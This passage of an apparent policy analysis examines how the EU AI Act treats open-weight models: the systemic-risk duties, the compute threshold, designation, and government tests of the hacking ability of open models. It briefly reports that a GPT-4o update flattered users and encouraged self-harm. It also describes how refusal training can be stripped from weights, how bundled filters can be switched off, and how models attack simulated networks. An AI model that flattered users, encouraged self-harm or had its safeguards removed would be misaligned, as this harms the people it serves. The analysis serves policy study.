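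The laboratory could try to mitigate risk through its licence, since the guidelines permit narrow safety restrictions in an open-source licence and the Code mentions usage restrictions as one way to limit availability. However, *Beyond the Binary* (2026) concludes that legal protection offers little practical security once weights are public, citing allegations that people used Meta's open-weight models for military purposes, which the licence prohibited. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* also finds that restrictions often disappear when someone modifies a model and uploads the new version.

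Point (c) concerns serious incidents. An active community around an open model may notice problems early, and a public forum could be one channel for reporting them. But the provider still has to read those reports, investigate and inform the AI Office. Under the Code, a provider that becomes aware its model was involved has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. A provider of downloaded weights will often know less about the cause than a company with its own usage records, and the Code allows for this by requiring information only to the best of the signatory's knowledge.

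Publication most clearly affects point (d), the cybersecurity duty, because the Code's security measures for a model apply only until its weights are publicly available. Before then, the laboratory must guard the weights against theft by outsiders and its own staff. Publication removes the reason for securing the weights but does not make them secure. The laboratory would presumably still have to secure any unreleased version.

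Publication can also reduce the work of other providers. Under the Code, a signatory may skip the independent evaluations and the arrangements for evaluator access if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable reference model. The signatory needs enough information about the reference model, including the weights if another company developed it. Our laboratory's fully documented model could serve as the reference once the laboratory has completed its own assessment and reported it to the AI Office. A model released before the Code existed would not need that assessment. A later model that is less capable than a published one is also exempt from the Code's security measures.

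### Objections from both directions

*Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) argues that the Act's open-source exceptions reduce its ability to mitigate risk, because open models are widely available to the public. But the exceptions for general-purpose models remove no safety duties, since Chapter V places none on closed models below the systemic-risk tier either. The authorities do lose information that might have helped them spot a dangerous model early. Most of the complaint is about the systemic-risk threshold, which, according to the paper, would capture only the most advanced models, such as GPT-4 and Gemini.

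Stability AI, an open developer, raised the opposite concern in 2023, complaining that Parliament's draft took a "one size fits all" approach to models and might stifle grassroots innovation. The Act's two tiers addressed this for smaller developers, but all developers above the threshold still have the same duties. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) adds that the systemic-risk criterion is intentionally vague. That fairly describes the Commission's power to designate models, but is less true of the compute presumption, which sets a numerical threshold. Not all open-source advocates object to the exclusion. In *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, written for Linux Foundation Europe, Osborne (2025) welcomed the Act's recognition of open source and told developers that the exemptions "are not blank cheques".

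The information argument does not address the concern that the Act's duties could hinder innovation. Recital 102 lists benefits of open models for research and growth, and these benefits also apply to models above 10^25 FLOP. If anything, researchers may gain more from access to a very capable model than from another small one. A developer could accept that publication does not replace testing and still argue for lighter duties on open models, because the full duties might delay or deter valuable releases. As a compromise, *Beyond the Binary* proposes letting only verified researchers download frontier models that exceed safety thresholds but offer clear scientific benefit. A provider of a model with systemic risk would not give up an exemption by restricting access this way, because the Act's open-source exemption does not cover such models.

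Lawmakers who reject lighter duties for open models must also assume that the harm the full duties prevent outweighs the benefits they delay or deter. Recital 104 takes this for granted. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies clear benefits of open-weight development, but also uncertainty about how well safeguards for open-weight models will work and how much risk these models add compared with closed ones.

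## Whether publishing weights raises or lowers risk

A provider that publishes a model's weights loses control over how people use the model, but outsiders can then study it, improve it and defend themselves with it. The frontier duties are easier to justify for open models if the loss of control creates more danger than outsiders' work removes. Tests in 2026 give some reason to think it does for cyberattacks, because open models can now attack weakly defended networks in simulations and trail the best closed models by only a few months. The evidence on biological weapons is much thinner, and almost nobody has measured the benefits of publishing weights.

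### What the provider gives up

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released that August and that has had more than three million downloads a month. If testers found a similar fault in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could stop distributing it but could not replace the copies people already have.

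Websites that host models can take them down. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, this is a significant barrier to many casual misusers, but determined ones can still find a copy stored or uploaded elsewhere. Similarly, if a developer releases a corrected version, companies that have built products on the downloaded weights may never install it.

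People who run a downloaded model can also easily switch off any filter that came with it. Cloud companies that host open models for customers still have some control, since they can filter requests on their own servers. The largest models need expensive hardware, so many users probably depend on these hosts, but a well-funded attacker can run the models without them.

Staged access lets a provider keep control of a model for longer and stop if something goes wrong. In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai had trained the model to find security flaws. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the model became much better at exploiting them than Z.ai had intended, and more than doubled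 its predecessor's score on a test of that skill. A delay gives a provider time to discover such unintended abilities, but the provider still can't undo the release once the weights are out.

A leak or theft of weights, like publication, is irreversible, but it happens without the provider's consent and possibly without any safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Such a theft would bring most of the dangers of publication but few of its benefits, because researchers could hardly study stolen weights openly.

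A restrictive licence is hard to enforce once weights are public. If it forbids broad categories of use, it may reduce the benefits of publication more than the dangers, because law-abiding companies are more likely to respect it than criminals are.

### How far open models trail closed ones

If open models are well behind closed ones, defenders have time to prepare before anyone can download a model with dangerous abilities. Estimates of the lag range from three months to about a year.

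The research group Epoch AI tracks how far open-weight models lag behind the most capable models with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In October 2025, it put the average lag at three months, or about 7 points, similar to the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. In May 2026, it found an average lag of four months, or 8 points, for the period since January. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* used the same index but put the lag at roughly a year, so the estimate depends on the method of comparison.

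Government testers have concentrated on hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from novice level to those suited to experts with over ten years' experience. It also had them attack a simulated corporate network, a task it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks. In the network attack, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. In 2025 the institute had measured open-weight models as six to ten months behind closed ones.

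Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared GLM-5.2 with closed models on a wider set of tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged the model's hacking ability similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and its overall ability similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. The most recent estimate, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* in October 2026, put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models on hacking.

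| Tester and date | Ability | Open models | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | Average of the best | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average of the best | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
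| UK AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

Lyptus Research, whose study The Decoder reported, arrived at a similar figure of 5.7 months for hacking, using a set of 291 tasks.

These figures don't clearly show whether the gap is closing. UK AISI found that it had narrowed for hacking, while Epoch AI's general average rose slightly. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had observed. The institute warned that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. On Epoch AI's measure, open models had not caught up with these two by October, because a lag of six or seven months puts GLM-5.3, released in August, level with closed models from early 2026, before either appeared.

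Public benchmarks may also make open models look closer to closed models than they are, because developers can train on published test questions, deliberately or by accident. On a well-known public science test, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 91% and GPT-5.5 at 96%. On CAISI's own unpublished programming test, they scored 42% and 78%. CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek also found the largest gaps in software engineering and hacking.

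### What open models can do in an attack

The most informative public evaluation of an open model's hacking ability is probably the one that British and American government testers ran together in July 2026. They examined Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, days before the planned release of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used two main tests.

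In the first, ExploitBench, a model receives 41 known vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and must turn each into as powerful an attack as it can. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target, while the best closed models reached it in 20 of the 41 cases on average.

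The second test used UK AISI's simulated corporate network, where a full attack takes 32 steps. On average, Kimi K3 completed 17 steps, GLM-5.2 completed 11, and the best US models completed 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, compared with six or seven out of ten for the strongest publicly released closed models. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks without human help if someone gave it initial access.

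The simulated network had no defenders and did not penalise actions that would set off alarms in a real one. As TechInformed pointed out, one success shows that Kimi K3 can finish the attack under test conditions, but not how reliably it could attack real companies. The testers also ran fewer tests than usual because of the way Moonshot hosted the model.

Open models can be much cheaper to use. On tasks that both models always solved, UK AISI calculated that DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task at the developer's advertised price, while Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. An attacker could therefore afford far more attempts, and so could a hospital checking its own network for security flaws.

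Firefox's developers publish the code of some security fixes before users receive the update, so for a time anyone can see a fix that most browsers lack. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

Closed models can do this too. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes, and that its publicly available models could also build some when their safeguards were turned off. But Anthropic's customers cannot normally turn those safeguards off, whereas anyone with enough hardware can run GLM-5.3 without permission.

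### Whether safeguards in published weights last

Most developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in its released form and found that it refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but none of ten tasks that involved building attacks and stated no malicious purpose. The model answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI did not test modified versions, so its results are a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

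Researchers have repeatedly shown that people can remove a model's trained refusals by modifying its weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews several such studies and describes safety training as shallow and cheap to reverse. In one of these studies, researchers also removed a closed model's protections through its provider's customisation service. Closed models therefore have the same weakness, but their providers can monitor, restrict or shut down such a service.

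Removing dangerous material from the training data works better, because the model never learns it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence that models trained on filtered data can resist malicious retraining about ten times as effectively as models with defences added afterwards. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, filtering works best when the developer removes a whole technical field, such as biology relevant to weapons, but it does little to keep a model from becoming toxic or losing its refusals. One group filtered its data using less than 1% of the compute needed for training, but also removed many harmless documents. Another group tried filtering with gpt-oss and found it ineffective.

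It is also unclear whether filtering could limit a model's hacking ability, since attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Removing everything useful to an attacker might leave a model unable to help repair software. This uncertainty matters because hacking is the dangerous ability for which the evidence on open models is strongest.

Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained the model for harmful purposes and reported that even these versions did not reach its thresholds for high capability. That result depended on the model's limited capabilities, so it would not carry over to a more capable successor. But a provider can use this method to test the worst case before an irreversible release, which an ordinary test of a model's refusals does not do.

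### What researchers and defenders gain

CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 shows what published weights make possible. Z.ai had already released the weights, so CAISI could download the model, run it on its own servers without access to the company's service, and check some of the company's published scores. With Kimi K3, whose weights were not yet public, the testers had to work around Moonshot's hosting. UK AISI also uses open weights to research what happens inside models. DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the best then available.

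Open weights also have uses unrelated to safety. Researchers who cannot afford to train a large model can adapt one to a minority language, and a hospital can run one on its own computers so that patient data stays there.

Open-weight models have already helped some defenders. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the model-hosting company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a security breach, and Cisco released open models that search code for vulnerabilities. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argued that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic also quoted in the article, called this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which a hospital cannot do.

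Kimi K3's debut turned this disagreement into a public campaign. On 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Palantir and 22 other companies warned the US government in an open letter against restricting open models (Lichtenberg, 2026). By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026).

The signatories conceded that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that closed models can also fail in ways outsiders cannot see. They added that if only a few companies control advanced AI, a failure at one could affect everyone. They drew a parallel with open-source software, which many people can inspect and now supports most of the internet.

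The letter contains no data on how many attacks open models have helped stop. The comparison with software is also imperfect, because programmers can read source code and correct a particular line, but nobody can read a model's billions of weights that way. Some signatories would profit from wider use of open models, Nvidia by selling chips and Microsoft by renting out computing. But Google and OpenAI, whose leading models are closed, also signed, so commercial interest does not explain the whole list.

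Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). It sells access to closed models, and some critics accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied this in a reply published by Anthropic and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. But he doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and proposed mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. This proposal is close to the EU's rules for its upper tier of models.

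Open models can also reduce dependence on a few suppliers. A customer who has downloaded a model can keep using it if the developer raises prices, changes the model or goes out of business. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) nevertheless warned in November of a new dependence on China, where developers produce many of the leading open models. It described their release as a deliberate Chinese strategy backed by state policy and money, and its first group of recommendations was to build an American alternative. The committee seems to worry mainly about who will supply future versions, since Chinese companies cannot take back models already published.

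### Marginal risk in 2024 and since

Defenders of open models often argue that a release raises risk only if it adds to the harm people can already do. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues asked critics to identify a specific threat, consider the existing tools and defences, and show how much an open model would add. They found that research at the time was insufficient to show this for cyberattacks and biological weapons, among other threats. That year, the US telecommunications agency NTIA found that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but it recommended building the capacity to monitor them and act if capabilities grew.

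That way of posing the question is still useful, but the evidence on hacking has changed. In 2024 it was reasonable to compare an open model with a search engine or a textbook, but neither can work through a 32-step attack on a simulated network, as Kimi K3 did in one attempt. The relevant comparison is now with closed models, and it depends on which version an attacker can use.

UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, to measure their full capabilities. By that comparison, Kimi K3 adds little risk because stronger models already exist. But criminals have to use the public versions of those models, which have filters and monitoring. They might get more help from Kimi K3 than from a stronger model that blocks the request, which would make Kimi K3's marginal risk larger than the gap in ability implies. However, according to the *International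 AI Safety Report 2026*, attackers still get past the safeguards of closed models at a high rate, which reduces that marginal risk. Nobody has published a test that measures the combined effect.

Judging releases one at a time can also hide how much risk they add together. In November 2025, CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model yet. GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model when it appeared in June 2026, Kimi K3 surpassed it at hacking in July, and by October Epoch AI ranked GLM-5.3 first among open models at hacking. Each developer could have said that its model added only a little to what people could already download. If ten successive releases each raised expected harm by 5%, none would look alarming, but together they would raise it by 63%.

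The marginal-risk argument compares each release with the risk from models already available. A provider can withdraw a closed model that turns out to be a mistake, which lowers the baseline for the next release. Published weights can't be recalled, so with open models the baseline can only stay the same or rise. This makes the argument a weaker defence of a long series of releases, even when it is correct about each one, but it doesn't show that the accumulated risk is already large.

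### Which risks openness seems to raise or lower

The best-documented harm from open weights is synthetic child sexual abuse imagery. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for creating it. This is strong evidence that people misuse published models in ways their developers cannot stop. It is weaker support for denying the exemption to models with systemic risk. Image generators generally take far less computation to train than those models, so the Act's systemic-risk duties would probably not have applied to them.

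Openness probably raises the risk of cyberattacks, at least in the short term. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) reports a security consultant's account that, soon after GLM-5.2's release, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get it to help them. It also reports that Graphistry, which had tested the model, recommended it for security work. Neither fact shows how many attacks people carried out or prevented with the model. Defenders may gain more in the long run if they use open models to find and fix flaws before attackers find them, but organisations that are slow to install updates would remain exposed in the meantime.

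Publishing weights plausibly raises the risk from biological weapons, but the size of the effect is unknown. Amodei worries that a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that leading models outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended chemistry and biology questions and at solving laboratory problems. Open models may reach that level within months, but UK AISI cautions that its estimate of their lag in hacking does not apply to other abilities. CAISI's biology test does not settle the question either, because it measured whether GLM-5.2 answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct.

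Publishing weights most clearly lowers the risks of relying on a company's word and on its continued service, because outsiders can check the model for faults and customers can keep running it. This protection is only partial. The House Homeland Security Committee warned that Chinese models can behave differently from others in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect, and testers who have the weights still need to know what to look for.

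Better measurements will be hard to get, partly because open models are hard to monitor. A company that runs a closed model can count the attempts at misuse it detects, although it may not publish the number. Nobody has such records for a model that people run on their own computers. The House Homeland Security Committee found that companies across the American economy already use Chinese open models widely but that much of this use is hard to track, and criminals have more reason than companies to hide their use.

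## How a model is classified, and why openness plays no part

A model enters the Act's upper tier based on what it can do, how much compute its provider used to train it and, in some cases, how many people use it. Publishing the weights does not change a model's tier, although it makes some of the criteria harder to apply. Evidence on whether open release raises or lowers risk does not affect the classification either.

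A model is classified as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, under Article 51(1)(a), or if it is designated, under Article 51(1)(b). The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models.

Article 51(1)(a) calls for "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", including benchmarks, to identify high-impact capabilities. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines left the choice of these tools to later legislation. Until then, the practical test is the compute presumption in Article 51(2), which applies without any decision by the Commission.

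### Notifying the Commission

Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks, once the model meets the threshold or the provider knows that it will. Providers usually know before training starts, because they have to reserve the computers. The Commission therefore expects them to estimate a model's compute before the large pre-training run, the initial phase in which the model acquires its general abilities. A provider has two weeks to report an estimate above 10^25 FLOP, and should otherwise keep monitoring the model's compute for as long as it develops the model, including after release.

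The notification should give the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain how the provider arrived at it. If a provider doesn't notify, the Commission can fine it and designate the model anyway. The duties then apply from the day the model met the condition, even if the Commission found out much later. These rules also apply to open models, though recital 112 gives another reason to notify early, before an open release.

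### What counts toward the threshold

The 10^25 figure is cumulative. As a general rule, the European Commission asks providers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This covers pre-training, fine-tuning and any other computation that directly updates the weights.

For most language models, a simple approximation gives the bulk of the total:

C = 6 × N × D

C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters active for each token, and D is the number of tokens in the training run. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running the token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × 10^11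 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold.

The Commission's version of the formula uses the total number of parameters, but the Commission offers it only for some "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Many large open-weight models have a mixture-of-experts design and use only a small share of their parameters for each token, so using the total would greatly overstate their compute. If the model in the example had a trillion parameters but used 100 billion for each token, the formula would give 9 × 10^25 FLOP, which is ten times too high.

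The formula leaves out the compute used to relate each token to the rest of a long text. It also leaves out the compute used to produce synthetic data, which is training material generated by AI models. Providers must count the compute for synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including data they discarded. A laboratory that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100.

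This can push a model above the threshold. Suppose the 15 trillion tokens in the example include one trillion that the laboratory selected from 10 trillion generated by an equally large model. Generating each token takes only the first two operations per parameter, so this adds 2 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The total rises to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities.

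The openness of a provider's data, though not of its model, can affect the compute count. Providers need not count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because the Commission accepts that such data may be indistinguishable from other public data. Read literally, the rule would allow the laboratory to return to 9 × 10^24 FLOP by publishing its synthetic data. The Commission might well object to a provider that published data only to stay below the threshold, but the rule as written sets no condition about motive.

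Providers can also leave out compute spent on safety tests, failed experiments, and auxiliary models that score the main model's answers during training. A more important exclusion applies to distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one: the compute used to train the larger model does not count toward the smaller one's total. A laboratory could train a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, keep it private, and publish only a distilled version that retains much of its ability but falls far below the threshold.

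Instead of using the formula, a provider can multiply the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. For example, 10,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% of that speed for 60 days, perform about 2.1 × 10^25 operations. Less precise arithmetic makes each operation faster but does not reduce the count. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30% in the estimate, so a provider could in good faith report 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a model whose true total was 1.1 × 10^25.

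A provider cannot stay below the threshold by dividing development into stages, because the Commission treats all development after the large pre-training run as part of the same model. If a laboratory publishes weights after using 8 × 10^24 FLOP and then uses another 4 × 10^24 to improve them, the total for that model is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

The rules are more lenient for people who build on another provider's open weights. In principle, the compute used to train those weights counts toward the new model's total. But according to the European Commission, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For an open model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, far more than ordinary fine-tuning takes.

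### Whether a provider can argue that openness makes its model safer

A provider can contest the presumption when it notifies the European Commission. Under Article 52(2), it must show that its model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, does not present systemic risk. The duties for models with systemic risk continue to apply while the Commission considers the provider's arguments. Before rejecting them, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and hear its response.

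The provider's best chance of avoiding the classification is to show that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. It can submit benchmark results, or forecasts if training is unfinished, along with details of the model's design, size and training data. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification and considers how far its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A provider whose model used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and has mediocre scores would have a much easier case than one whose model used 10^26.

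Published weights could help prove such a claim, because the Commission could check the scores itself. However, a provider that notifies on time will often not have finished training the model, so it would have no final weights to publish.

A provider probably couldn't keep its model out of the upper tier by arguing that openness makes it safer, for example because thousands of outside researchers will look for faults in it or because defenders will use it to repair software. The Commission does not accept existing or planned safeguards as grounds for keeping a model out of that tier. It reasons that a model with high-impact capabilities still poses systemic risks, which the provider must continuously assess and mitigate. Safeguards count only toward that duty. It seems likely that the Commission would treat the benefits of openness the same way, because they may reduce the harm that a model's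 capabilities cause but do not change the capabilities. This is an inference, since the guidelines don't mention openness in this context.

The wording of the Act also makes it difficult to argue that openness is one of a model's "specific characteristics". Article 52(2) concerns the characteristics of the model, and Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose model "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". Publishing the weights of a model already offered through an interface does not make it any more or less capable. A provider could still ask the Court of Justice to read "specific characteristics" more broadly than the Commission does.

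A model has high-impact capabilities if it matches the most advanced models, even if it adds no new ability. This mostly prevents a provider from contesting classification on the grounds that people can already download an equally capable model. The provider may still use this marginal-risk argument when assessing risks under Article 55.

If an open provider's model lags behind the best closed ones, the provider could reasonably argue that it does not match the most advanced models. In 2026, government testers found leading open-weight models four to seven months behind on several measures. The provider of an equally capable closed model could make the same argument. The Commission expects the required level of capability to rise as models improve, but it has not defined how close to the best a model must be to count as one of the most advanced.

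Filtered training data is a borderline case. The Commission lists data curation among the facts that may be relevant to a model's capabilities, so a provider could point out that its model never learned how to make biological weapons. But a model that lacks only this knowledge may match the most advanced models at everything else, in which case the provider would be relying on a safeguard rather than on weaker overall capabilities.

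If the Commission accepts a provider's arguments, the frontier duties end on the day it informs the provider. A model that meets the open-source conditions would also regain the open-source relief. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later.

### Designation

The Commission can designate models that the compute presumption misses. An alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, can prompt a designation. The duties begin when the Commission informs the provider of its decision, so an open model keeps its relief until then.

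The Commission must consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces. The table shows how much outsiders can learn about each criterion from published weights.

| Annex XIII criterion | What published weights reveal |
|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters | The exact number |
| (b) Quality or size of the training data | Little, unless the provider also publishes the data |
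| (c) Training compute, or indications such as cost, time or energy | Only the model's size; an estimate also requires the number of training tokens |
| (d) Types of input and output | All of them |
| (e) Benchmark results, adaptability, autonomy and access to tools | Whatever outsiders find in their own tests |
| (f) Reach in the EU market, presumed high at 10,000 registered business users | Nothing |
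| (g) Number of registered end-users | Nothing |

Annex XIII has no formula for combining these criteria. The European Commission says a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. Criterion (e) would therefore be the natural basis for designating an open model that could carry out a long cyberattack by itself but took less than 10^25 FLOP to train.

Six months after designation, a provider can ask the Commission to reassess the model. It must offer objective, detailed and new reasons, for example that much stronger models have since appeared. If the Commission refuses, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

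Article 52 gives this right only to providers of designated models. A provider whose model entered the tier through the compute presumption can argue against the classification with its notification, but the article has no procedure for reconsidering the classification once the model becomes outdated. A model that was among the most advanced in 2026 could therefore, on the article's wording, still carry the frontier duties years later.

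### Counting the users of a downloaded model

Criteria (f) and (g) work well enough for closed models, because companies have records of their customers' accounts. But an open-weight model that people can download anonymously has no registered users in the literal sense, even if millions run it.

Under criterion (f), the Commission might argue that an unrestricted download is available to every business in the EU. That reading would make the word "registered" pointless and would treat an obscure model like a popular one as soon as somebody posted the weights.

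*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, proposed counting the users of open models through the companies that host them. It defined reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model. Each large host, such as a cloud company or a chatbot website, would report how many people sent a given model more than a set number of requests each month. If people can use a model without registering, the host would count internet addresses instead. The authority would then add up the figures for each model.

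Röttger and colleagues rejected download counts because they do not show how many people in the EU use a model in a given month. One download may serve a whole company, and automated software may download the same file every day without anyone using it. The researchers also left out people who run a model only for themselves, because they expected too few of them to matter when the threshold for reach would probably be in the millions.

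This would be a workable way to measure popular open models, but the duties in Chapter V fall on the model's provider, and a company that hosts someone else's model usually isn't the provider. The study did not address whether the Act allows the authority to demand these reports. The Commission can amend Annex XIII through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, so it could replace the count of registered users with a measure better suited to downloaded models.

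Even a complete count of users would be a poor measure of the most serious dangers of open weights. Röttger and colleagues linked reach mainly to biases that do little harm in one conversation but could shift public opinion over millions. A criminal who runs a modified model at home adds one user to the total, or none under the study's method. For this kind of misuse, the Commission would have to rely on the capability criteria.

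How far reach alone can justify putting a model in the upper tier is also disputed. According to the study, taking reach into account is legally feasible, and recital 111 presents a significant market impact due to reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. But Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities. In a statement published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, drafters of the Code's Safety and Security chapter called this link to capabilities the core of the definition. If they are right, the Commission would find it hard to designate a widely used open model with unremarkable capabilities.

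### Compute as a proxy and the DeepSeek episode

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that compute is useful for classifying models because it correlates with capabilities and risks, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. But the paper recommends using it only as an initial filter to flag models for closer scrutiny. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, criticised the Act's reliance on a single number as a significant shift away from technological neutrality.

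DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, showed how the compute threshold can miss a model close to the best. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, which used 37 billion parameters for each of its 14.8 trillion training tokens. By the formula, training V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. R1's additional training raised the total, but probably not past the threshold.

Designation is meant for such cases, but the Commission could not take decisions under Article 52 until 2 August 2025, more than six months after R1's release. Stronger models had appeared by then. R1's release therefore exposed a weakness in the compute presumption but did not test whether designation can correct it.

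The presumption can also catch too many models. As chips get cheaper, more laboratories can afford 10^25 FLOP, including some whose models are well behind the best. The Safety and Security chapter was written on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would have the frontier duties. In July 2026, shortly before the new enforcement powers took effect, the EU's model evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Even if only 15 providers had these duties, the unit would have fewer than three people for each.

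Fixing these problems would require moving the threshold in opposite directions. Raising it to 10^26 FLOP, the figure in the November 2023 draft, would let the AI Office concentrate on fewer models and would restore the relief for qualifying open-source models between the current threshold and the higher one. But the presumption would then miss more models that achieve a lot with little compute. Lowering the threshold would cover more of those efficient models but also add many unremarkable ones.

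Another study for the Commission's research centre, in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposes measuring capabilities more directly. It statistically condenses results from diverse benchmarks into a few scores, which would show how close a model is to the most advanced ones. This could have identified a model like R1. However, the Commission wants to hear from providers before training, when they have no benchmark results and could only forecast them.

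Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators this way. It does not appear to have used this power as of early December 2026.

The Commission does not appear to have designated any model by then either, or to have published the list of models with systemic risk that Article 52(6) requires. It has begun enforcing the Act in other ways. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Models can still fall in the upper tier, because the compute presumption applies without a decision. But without a public list, outsiders have to estimate which open models have crossed the threshold.

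## Which open-weight releases plausibly cross the line

At least three models with public weights took more than 10^25 FLOP to train: Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B and xAI's Grok-2. Mistral Large 2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 probably did too, and DeepSeek V4 Pro is so close to the threshold that its status depends on what the Commission counts. The three models that clearly exceed the threshold reached the market before August 2025, so their providers have until August 2027 to comply. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro came later and have no grace period, but their training compute is uncertain.

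Epoch AI made all the estimates in the table except the one for Kimi K3, which assumes that Moonshot trained the model on 30 trillion tokens.

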